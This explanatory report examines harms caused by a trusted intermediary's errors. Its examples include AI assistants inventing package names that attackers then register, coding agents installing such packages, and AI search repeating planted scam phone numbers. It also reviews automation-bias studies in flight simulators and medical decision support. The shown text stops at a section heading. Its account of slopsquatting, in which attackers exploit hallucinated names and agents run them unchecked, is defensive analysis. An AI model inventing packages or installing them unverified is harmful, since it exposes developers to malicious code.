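# Harms that arise from a trusted intermediary's mistakes rather than the user's own

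## What counts as the intermediary's mistake

A trusted intermediary is a person or system between a user and the world whose output the user acts on without checking all of it. Pharmacists, road maps, satellite navigation, search engines and AI assistants are examples. When one of them gets something wrong, the user can be harmed without having made a mistake.

Suppose two software developers each run an attacker's program on their own machines, but only one of them made a typing error. That developer wanted a package called requests, swapped two letters in the install command, and got a malicious package published under the misspelled name. The other asked an AI assistant for help and copied its install command exactly. The package in that command did not exist when the assistant produced the name, but a stranger had since published a malicious one under it.

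A package is code published for other people to use in their programs. A registry is a public catalogue that stores packages and distributes them by name. Python programmers use PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm. Together these registries host millions of packages, and a single command installs any of them. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can publish to either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. So anyone can generally claim a name that isn't taken.

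In typosquatting, attackers register a package name close to a real one and wait for people to mistype the real name. In slopsquatting, they register a plausible package name that language models tend to invent. These invented, or hallucinated, names made up between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package mentions that Churilov collected from five models in 2026.

What separates the two developers is the point at which the error entered. A user's own error is one that the user introduces, by mistyping a name, say, or choosing the wrong destination. An intermediary's error is one that the intermediary first introduces, in response to a request that was itself in order, meaning accurate and complete enough for a competent intermediary to serve. An exploited error is one from which a third party has arranged to profit, and either party's error can be exploited:

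| | Harm by accident | A third party has arranged to profit |
|---|---|---|
| User's own error | A driver enters the wrong town | A developer mistypes a name and hits one that a typosquatter registered |
| Intermediary's error | A map still shows a bridge that has fallen | A developer installs an invented name that an attacker registered |

Under these definitions, an error belongs to whoever introduced it, regardless of who is to blame. The developer who copied the command could have looked up the package first, and perhaps should have, but the intermediary still introduced the error. If every missed chance to check counted as the user's own error, almost no errors would count as the intermediary's, since a sufficiently suspicious user can check nearly anything.

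### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by how they relate to what the person intended. A slip is a failure of execution, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets a dose and delivers it late. In a mistake, the actions go as planned but the plan is wrong. Reason's examples are a physician who adjusts an antibiotic dose with the wrong formula, and a junior doctor who leaves the dose unchanged because they do not know that patients with kidney disease need it adjusted.

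The developer who mistyped the name made a slip. The one who copied the invented name carried out a bad plan exactly, so in Reason's terms the error has the form of a mistake, but the flaw in the plan came from an outside source. Reason's division locates the stage at which a person's action went wrong. It does not identify who supplied the flaw, so it cannot replace a division by origin. For example, the physician who writes 5 for 0.5 on a prescription makes a slip. For the patient who takes the tablets as directed, that slip is an intermediary's error, and the patient has made no slip.

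Reason's terms depend on there being an intention, so they are easier to apply to a nurse than to a language model. The definition of an intermediary's error avoids this difficulty because it requires only a wrong output in response to a request that was not itself wrong.

Reason's division helps explain who notices which errors. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, point out that slips conflict with the person's intention, so people can often catch them from the action itself. A typist may sense a wrong keystroke without looking at the screen. Mistakes produce no such conflict, so people discover them through a bad outcome, another person, or an obstacle that stops them going further, such as a door that won't open because they have the wrong key.

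An intermediary's error resembles a mistake in that the developer who pastes an invented name is doing exactly what they meant to do. As long as nobody has registered the name, the registry has nothing to deliver and the installation fails. *PackMonitor*, a 2026 paper on preventing invented package names, lists build failures among the ordinary consequences of such names. Once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds, so the harmful version of the error is harder to notice than the harmless one.

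### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as accepted vulnerability, in which a person gives someone else the chance to do harm and counts on their good will not to do it. Reliance can continue without trust. For example, people who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop may have to keep buying there. When reliance fails, people are disappointed, but those who trusted can also complain that the other person let them down or even betrayed them.

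On this account, nobody strictly trusts a road map, because a map has no good will to count on. Nguyen replies in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that there is another form of trust, which people can have towards objects when they rely on them without questioning their reliability. A climber trusts a rope in this sense when they stop wondering whether it will hold. Nguyen offers this as an addition to accounts like Baier's, and it fits a driver following spoken directions fairly well.

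In this report, an intermediary counts as trusted if the user relies on it, meaning that they act on its output without checking all of it, even if they doubt its accuracy. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make a similar distinction in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, their review of research on AI advice. They separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision), and note that a user may recognize that an answer needs checking and still rely on it. A developer who thinks AI assistants are sloppy but pastes a command from one because they are in a hurry is as exposed to its mistakes as a developer who admires AI assistants. So a survey of how much people say they trust an assistant does not measure how often its errors can hurt them.

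### What an intermediary's error is not

Deliberate deception can look like a mistake to the user. A travel agent who steers a client to a bad hotel for the commission gives false advice in answer to a proper request, but makes no error, because the advice does what the agent wanted. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, retells a John Updike story about an honest mistake, in which a father coaxes his small son to jump into a swimming pool and then misses the catch. The father meant well but misjudged what the two of them could manage. Baier remarks that incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will. This is a good practical reason to separate the two, because better information helps an honest intermediary but a dishonest one will use it to deceive more skilfully.

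Users can also misread correct output. In Python, the name used to import a package sometimes differs from its name in the registry. An assistant may write a correct import line, and a developer may then type the import name into an install command and fetch a different package. The assistant's output was right, so this is the user's error, though an easy one to make. Churilov found the same confusion when measuring hallucinations, as 26 names on an earlier list of supposedly invented packages came from correct import statements.

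Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. The participants did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. Blanchard and colleagues take this to suggest that the interaction can produce the gap between the participants and the models alone. The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from users misreading answers and how much from users describing the case badly, but either way it would be wrong to attribute every bad result to the model.

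Finally, an intermediary may faithfully carry out a bad request. If a developer asks an assistant to install a misspelled package and the assistant complies, the mistake is still the developer's. A more careful assistant might have questioned the name, but failing to catch an error doesn't change who made it, whether the user or the intermediary fails to catch it. Incomplete requests are harder to classify. If a driver names a town, the country has two towns of that name, and the navigation system silently picks the wrong one, it seems fairest to attribute the error to both, since the driver's request was ambiguous and the system chose how to interpret it.

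### Five cases

The driver who enters the wrong town is the simplest case. The error began with the driver, either as a slip (tapping the neighbouring line of the list) or as a mistake (sincerely believing that the hotel is in the other town). Only the driver knew the intended destination, so the driver was best placed to notice a slip. A passenger or the hotel might have caught the mistake. The device could not detect either, although displaying the distance or the county could have prompted a second look. This is the user's own error. It would have been the intermediary's if the driver had said the right name and the device had registered a different one.

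In the case of the map that still shows a fallen bridge, the driver asked for the right place and received a route that no longer exists. The map was accurate when it was drawn and became wrong when the bridge fell and the map wasn't updated. Local residents and the road authority could have noticed the error, and so could the map company if somebody had told it. The driver might notice only at the last moment, if there was daylight or a barrier. The error is clearly the intermediary's rather than the user's, but it is less clear who is responsible among the device maker, map supplier and road authority. A driver who had declined every map update for years would also be partly responsible.

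The assistant that invents a package is the clearest example of an intermediary's mistake among the five. In January 2026, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, described a nonexistent package called react-codeshift in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. A language model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. A developer who searched the registry for react-codeshift before January 14 would have found nothing and could have stopped. On that day Eriksen registered the name as a harmless placeholder, and from then on the same search would have found a package. If an attacker had registered the name first, the accidental error would have become an exploited one without any change in the model's output.

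Planted phone numbers are the hardest case to classify. Fraudsters post a number they control on review sites and message boards as if it were a company's help line, and a search engine or chatbot may then repeat it. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes this happening to a Las Vegas businessman who was trying to reach a cruise line. His request was in order, so the error was not his. But the false number was already on the web, so on a strict reading the intermediary did not introduce the error either.

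On the better reading, the intermediary erred when it went from "some web pages give this number" to "this is the company's number". Fraudsters supplied the number, and the system presented it as fact. On this reading, a third party both provoked and exploited the intermediary's error. The reading is weaker when the planted source is more credible. Fraudsters now hack university and government websites and hide their numbers there, according to Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, and a careful human clerk might believe such a page too. The cruise line could have recognized the false number at once, but the caller had far less to go on. The businessman mostly blamed the crooks and himself, while the Post's columnist largely blamed Google.

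AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes a man who began receiving voicemails about erratic drivers because Google's AI had given out his private number as a police line in Salem. His wife, a researcher named Mitchell, could not find the number anywhere else on the internet and concluded that the AI had made it up. If she was right, the error began with the intermediary, and no one had planted the number for gain.

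The definitions also fit poorly, for a different reason, when an agent installs the package itself. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by running commands, while an assistant, in the narrower sense, only suggests them. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) observes that coding agents remove the developer who might otherwise have looked at the package name. The user made a proper request for a working project, so the error was not the user's own. But the user never saw the name and so never acted on it, which means that reliance here has to mean handing over the task. Automation bias, the tendency to use automated cues instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, can affect the decision to delegate, but it cannot explain the failure to question a package name that no one read.

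The mistake can also be made before the agent is involved. Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to a batch of 47 instruction files for agents, which a language model had written and someone had published in October 2025 without apparent human review. People copied the files until 237 code repositories contained the name. After Eriksen registered it, downloads continued at one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the files. Those agents were faithfully carrying out a bad instruction. The mistake was still an intermediary's, but the model that wrote the files had made it months earlier, and the people who published and copied them had the best chance of noticing it.

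The two developers at the start may suffer identical damage. But people may be worse at spotting a wrong name that someone else supplied, one assistant can give the same wrong name to many people, and an attacker can query the assistant beforehand to learn what that name will be. The person harmed may also not be the one who could have prevented the harm. Which of these features of the risk depend on who made the error?

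## How people notice, or miss, errors they did not make

There is reason to expect people to catch fewer of a trusted intermediary's errors than of their own. They notice many of their own slips because they did something other than what they intended. Someone else's error involves no such mismatch, so nothing alerts them to it. They also check a source less when they trust it.

The evidence for these claims comes from typists, proofreaders, students in a simple flight simulator and professional pilots. Hardly any of the experiments compare the same error from two different sources, so what we can conclude from each depends a good deal on the kind of error it covers.

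### Slips at the keyboard

Kalfaoğlu and Stafford (2013) asked people to type 100 sentences without seeing what they typed. Wrong keystrokes, and the keystrokes right after them, were slower than comparable correct ones. The typists could not see their errors, so the slowing afterwards suggests that they were picking up something from the movement itself.

The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had people type on a computer that sometimes displayed errors the typists had not made and sometimes corrected, without telling them, errors they had made. National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* describes one version, in which 24 typists typed 600 words and said after each one whether they had typed it correctly. They said they had mistyped around 70 percent of the words with inserted errors and had correctly typed around 90 percent of the words with corrected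 errors. But their fingers slowed only after errors they had actually made. Logan and Crump concluded that typists monitor themselves in two ways, through largely unconscious feedback from the fingers and through what appears on the screen.

The slowing fits the argument, because the typists slowed after their own errors but not after the computer's. But the slowing had little effect on what they reported. When the computer hid an error, they mostly believed that they had typed the word correctly. When it inserted one, they mostly noticed that the word was wrong, because they knew which word they were trying to type, but they thought the error was their own.

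People also miss some of their own errors. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, collected 14,841 typing errors from people who heard a word and had 1.8 seconds to type it, with their typing visible on the screen. The typists reported 69 percent of their errors in one dataset and 68 percent in the other. They sometimes pressed backspace to change a letter and then said they had made no error. People typing at their own pace may well catch more of their errors.

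These typists noticed their own errors about as often as Logan and Crump's typists noticed the computer's. The tasks differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it gives no reason to think that the source of an error much affects whether people consciously notice it when they know what the right output looks like.

Who made an error may affect how people respond to it more than whether they notice it. Neuroscience News' *Mindful Mistakes* describes an experiment in which 76 young adults judged which way an arrow pointed while researchers recorded their brain activity. A triangle usually appeared after each answer, but sometimes an unexpected image, such as a frog or an anchor, followed a correct answer. At first, brain activity after these surprises resembled activity after a real mistake. More than a second later, only real mistakes were followed by sustained activity and slower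 responses. Jan Wessel, one of the researchers, interprets the sustained activity as the brain preparing to avoid repeating the mistake. If so, people may adjust less after a failure they did not cause, although the experiment did not test how people respond to bad advice.

An intermediary's errors are hard to notice largely because people consult intermediaries about things they don't already know. A developer who mistypes "requests" knows how to spell it and may catch the mistake at a glance. When developers ask an assistant to recommend a package, they usually don't know the right name, so they are less likely to notice a wrong one. An experienced Python programmer would have a fair chance of noticing if an assistant misspelled "requests", because they already know the name.

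### Checking one's own text and a stranger's

Proofreading seems to show the opposite, since many writers find their own typos hard to see. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) had students write a short essay on student life and then look for errors in either that essay or another student's. According to Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, students who checked their own essays found 20 percent fewer errors than students who had read someone else's essay three times before checking it. Daneman and Stainton attributed this to writers remembering their text so well that they read what they expect to find. After two weeks, the writers did just as well on their own essays as on a familiar essay by someone else.

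The finding has not held up well. In Burgoyne's near-replication with 63 students, those who checked their own essays found slightly more of the errors than those who checked someone else's (88.6 percent against 83.3 percent). In a further experiment, some of the students studied an essay before checking it. Among these, students who checked their own essays found fewer errors than those who checked someone else's (82.8 percent against 88.8 percent). Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the comparisons, Burgoyne estimated that writers do worse on their own text by 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better, which is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction or none at all.

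Daneman and Stainton, like Burgoyne, planted the errors that writers looked for. In Burgoyne's experiments, an experimenter first corrected each writer's real mistakes, and a program then added 20 new ones. The writers in both studies were therefore looking in their own text for errors they had not made, and the researchers had told them that the errors were there. The studies test how familiarity with a finished text affects a deliberate search, not whether people notice their own slips as they make them, which the typing experiments measured.

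In Burgoyne's second experiment, students found 88.2 percent of the misspellings that produced a non-word, such as "nofes" for "notes", but only 83.2 percent of the cases in which one real word had replaced another. An invented package name resembles the wrong real word because nothing about its form shows that it is wrong. Detection can be much lower when errors occur naturally instead of being planted. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, readers marked only 54 percent of the naturally occurring errors in two texts that they had not written. That figure isn't comparable with the 68 or 69 percent of their own slips that typists reported, because the errors were of different kinds.

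People can be more critical of faulty reasoning when they think it is someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked people to justify their answers to reasoning problems and then evaluate other people's arguments about the same problems. In one trial, the researchers presented a participant's own argument as another person's. More than half of those who didn't notice the switch rejected the argument. According to Discover's article of the same title, about half of the participants noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them from the final analysis. The excluded participants tended to have done well on the logic tests, so the result may partly describe inattentive people.

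Even so, this evidence makes it hard to argue that people are generally blind to other people's errors. Trouche's participants were judging an anonymous stranger and had no other task. Someone who relies on a trusted intermediary is usually busy with something else, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that trust reduces checking.

### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people watch less carefully when a computer is also monitoring. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with their aircraft, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events in all.

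Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It was right on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but said all the other instruments were always accurate.

This design allows two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it.

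| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid missed only 3 percent of the six events, so the events were not hard to see. With the aid, students missed about 41 percent of the same events on the same instruments. That is also the figure in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), an account of the published version of the study. (Skitka's discussion gives an accuracy of 65 percent on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59 percent.)

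The students also followed about 65 percent of the wrong directives. Only one student resisted all six, and 23 percent followed every one.

They did this without thinking especially highly of the aid. Afterwards, they estimated on average that it had reported about 81 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its directives had been correct. They underestimated its reliability, yet still failed to check it against instruments they knew to be perfect. Blanchard and colleagues describe this gap between recognizing that an answer may be wrong and verifying it.

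In Skitka's table of correlations, though, students who thought the aid gave more bad directives made fewer errors of both kinds. (The accompanying text has the relationship reversed, with the students who rated the aid most reliable making the fewest errors, but the table's figures don't support that.) Commission errors were most strongly associated with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, with a correlation of 0.66. These correlations come from 39 students who gave their opinions after the flights, so the students may have formed those opinions to explain their own behavior.

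The study is good evidence that having an aid reduces checking, but weaker evidence about an invented package name. The students had a perfect source of contrary information on the same screen, whereas a developer may have nothing comparable, especially once an attacker has published a convincing package under that name. If no available information contradicts the command, following it isn't a commission error in Skitka's sense.

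### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who followed a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed every participant both sources. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a plane and heard a loud bang. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, while the gauges indicated a failure in engine 2. Each student made 18 choices, across which Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so a group with no overall preference would average zero.

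The average was 0.01. Students generally went with whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equal. Scenarios about a car engine and a nuclear reactor produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than discounting them. Skitka found this encouraging because designers can make information more prominent, while a deep-seated preference for computers would be very hard to change.

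The inference is reasonable but indirect. The scenarios had no joystick or moving target, and they gave each source's reliability as a percentage. Any of these differences could have made people more careful. The report also does not record where the students in the simulator were looking. An average near zero can also hide individual preferences. In the plane scenario, the scores formed two clusters, with some students leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

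In the car and reactor scenarios, students also preferred acting to doing nothing. When only one source called for action, they tended to follow it, whichever source it was. For example, the reactor average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. In the car scenario, students leaned towards stopping the car in a safe neighborhood but not in a dangerous one. The aid in the simulator typically recommended action when the gauges indicated that no action, or a different one, was needed. Some of the 3.92 commission errors may therefore reflect a readiness to act rather than deference to a computer, and an install command is also an instruction to act.

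Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer falsely told experienced pilots that an engine was on fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although they knew of five other indicators they could check and said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The pilots may have glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected, or they may have filled in the memory later, so asking people whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

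### A second person, a warning and some training

If people miss errors because they don't look, a second person might help. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and the rest in pairs. The co-pilot in each pair helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Some students heard only that they could verify the aid's directives, others heard that they must, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

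Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Neither having a co-pilot nor seeing the "Verify" prompt changed either number significantly, and telling students that they must verify didn't help significantly either. Only the training about the errors themselves made a difference. Students who received it still followed 2.59 of the six wrong directives, but that was about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students given the ordinary instructions. Students told that they must verify followed 3.31.

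The training did not reduce omission errors. One likely reason is that people can check a directive when they receive it, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid fails to report. To catch such an event, they have to keep watching the gauges as if they had no aid, which defeats much of the purpose of having one.

A second person might still help, despite the result for pairs. The co-pilots had sums to do, and they saw the same prompts from the same aid as the pilots. A colleague with nothing else to do, or with a separate source of information, might catch more errors. But just adding someone to share responsibility may not help much, because people often put in less effort when they work as a group.

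Mosier and colleagues tested another remedy, accountability, by imposing it on some of the pilots in their study, but it had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable.

### When reliance is reasonable

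Overall, students who had the aid did better than those who did not, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the twelve that the aid got wrong. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often an aid errs and how serious its errors are. Every event counted the same in the simulator, but in a real cockpit a false fire warning can matter far more than a missed radio call.

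Not checking is also sometimes sensible. The gauges were always right, but looking at them took attention away from the moving target, and the aid was usually right too. People who verified everything they got from pharmacists, maps and search engines would have little time for anything else.

This defense applies only partly to Skitka's students. Those with the aid did not track the target significantly better than those without it, and they reported just as much effort and difficulty. They became less vigilant without freeing much attention. A student who used the aid's prompts and also checked the gauges could have outperformed both groups.

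Skitka's students were also earning course credit, and people with more at stake may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks that resembled their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. This is a good reason not to apply the simulator's percentages to professionals at work. But expertise does not always prevent these errors, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts doing a familiar task.

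### Newer AI tools and loss of confidence

Recent research suggests that people over-rely on AI systems, as they did on older cockpit aids. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists and appears to vary in size with the task, interface and accountability. It cites a large experiment in which people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point and members of the public received AI recommendations on an identification task. When the recommendation was wrong, the West Point participants' odds of following it were about 60 percent lower than the public's. The comparison does not show whether the difference came from training, motivation or the kind of person who goes to West Point.

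Such figures are hard to interpret because people who agree with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgment. It also calls earlier research inconclusive on whether inexperience, mental workload or trust in the system consistently makes automation bias worse. The effect of time pressure is similarly unclear.

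There is also evidence of the opposite tendency, known as algorithm aversion. In research associated with Berkeley Dietvorst, people abandoned algorithms after seeing them make even minor mistakes, and judged them more harshly than human advisers. If this aversion were strong enough, an intermediary that made many errors would soon lose its users, and its errors would do limited harm.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how errors affect people's use of a generative AI tool that draws diagrams. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents whenever it produced the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams,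 which a person would have drawn correctly, did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

Participants bid less for the tool when they had seen it make more errors, but only slightly less. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. Actual bids fell by six cents over the range in which this benchmark fell by 20. Participants also undervalued the most reliable tool by far the most. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some of this may be because they doubted that they could do it well.

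People can lose confidence only over errors they know about. Anthis and colleagues showed participants which diagrams had failed, but a student in Skitka's simulator who never looked at the gauge could not know that the aid had missed something. Likewise, a developer whose invented package installs normally has no reason to think less of the assistant that suggested it.

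## Wrong advice from medical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. Some systems check prescriptions and show an alert when a medicine looks dangerous, while others mark suspicious spots on a scan. Doctors can also describe a case to a language model and get a list of likely diagnoses.

Wrong advice from medical decision support reaches the patient through a clinician. The software causes harm that the patient would otherwise have escaped only if four conditions hold: the advice is wrong, the clinician would have decided correctly without it, the clinician follows it, and nobody else catches the mistake in time. The probability of such harm is the product of the probabilities of these conditions, each calculated given that the earlier ones hold. Most experiments focus on whether clinicians follow the advice.

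Wrong advice may do no additional harm if the clinician would have made the wrong decision without it. In that case, the patient only misses the help that better advice would have given.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

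Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
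|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points. The difference was probably larger for physicians who read the wrong advice, since only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

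The training did not make these physicians immune, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Other researchers have tried behavioral nudges with AI-trained physicians and, as Blanchard and colleagues note, general warnings with medical students.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it measures how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, not the net effect of having an adviser. Even the faulty adviser was better than none if unaided physicians would have scored 65 percent on these cases, but it did harm if they would have scored 80 percent. The 14-point gap may include both physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis and physicians who would have been wrong alone and missed the correction that the other group received.

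### Comparing aided and unaided decisions

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients each. Every patient's list included one medicine that was clearly dangerous for them. In some scenarios the students had no alerts. In others the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and in the rest it missed that medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the built-in drug reference.

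| Share of scenarios | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students caught about half of the dangerous medicines on their own, but only 22 percent when the software failed to flag them. So the faulty software led students to miss dangers they would otherwise have noticed. The missing alerts may not explain the whole drop, because the same scenarios included a false alarm, and students who had just dealt with one alert may have felt that the checking was done.

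Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced errors. Students made 0.57 errors per scenario with no alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with incorrect ones, counting a missed danger and a needlessly withheld medicine as equally bad. At those rates, the software would do more harm than good only if it failed in more than about a third of scenarios. That threshold is rough, partly because people may check a more reliable system less, which would make each failure more harmful.

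*Automation Bias in Mammography*, an influential 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found even larger effects of wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

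Dratsch and colleagues report no unaided readings, so some of the drop could be because the 12 mammograms were harder. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* illustrates this possibility. Primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from 21 images, first alone and then with advice from a fictitious AI that was wrong on three of them. They were less accurate on those three images even before they saw any advice, and the gap widened afterward, which suggests that the images were harder and that the wrong advice also had an effect.

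Comparing each reader's aided and unaided judgments of the same image avoids much of this problem. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with software that marked suspected aneurysms and once without it. The software placed at least one false mark on half of the scans.

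The three least experienced radiologists were certain that the falsely marked spots were normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

Some clinicians may follow advice they don't believe and pass its consequences on to the patient. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, residents sometimes graded an image correctly despite a misleading AI risk estimate. In 19.4 percent of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to match the estimate.

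*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a fairly direct estimate of how often physicians give up correct answers. The researchers compared 736 pairs of answers from 46 physicians, with one answer in each pair given alone and the other with a model's help. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6 percent of the time (confidence interval 51.0 to 78.4) and gave it up about 35 percent of the time. Physicians were less likely to resist wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation.

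Even so, the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 percent alone to 82.6 percent with the model. They had made many errors on their own, and when the model was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 64.3 percent of the time.

Researchers can also count reversals as a share of all decisions, which produces much smaller figures. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Of 560 aided estimates, 38 (about 7 percent) replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one that agreed with the AI, and 29 corrected an earlier error.

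The 7 percent is a share of all 560 estimates, including many for which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often wrong advice misled the participants. The result also depends on what counts as improvement. Slightly more judgments changed for the worse than for the better at the 25 percent line, but the aided estimates were closer to the truth on average. Everyone worked alone first and with the AI two weeks later, so some of the 38 changes may have happened only because people judged the same image differently the second time.

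Wrong advice is not the only reason people abandon correct answers. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing an AI's recommendation. In 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their original diagnosis, so wrong advice about the main diagnosis could explain at most 13 of the changes.

### Experience, time pressure and difficulty

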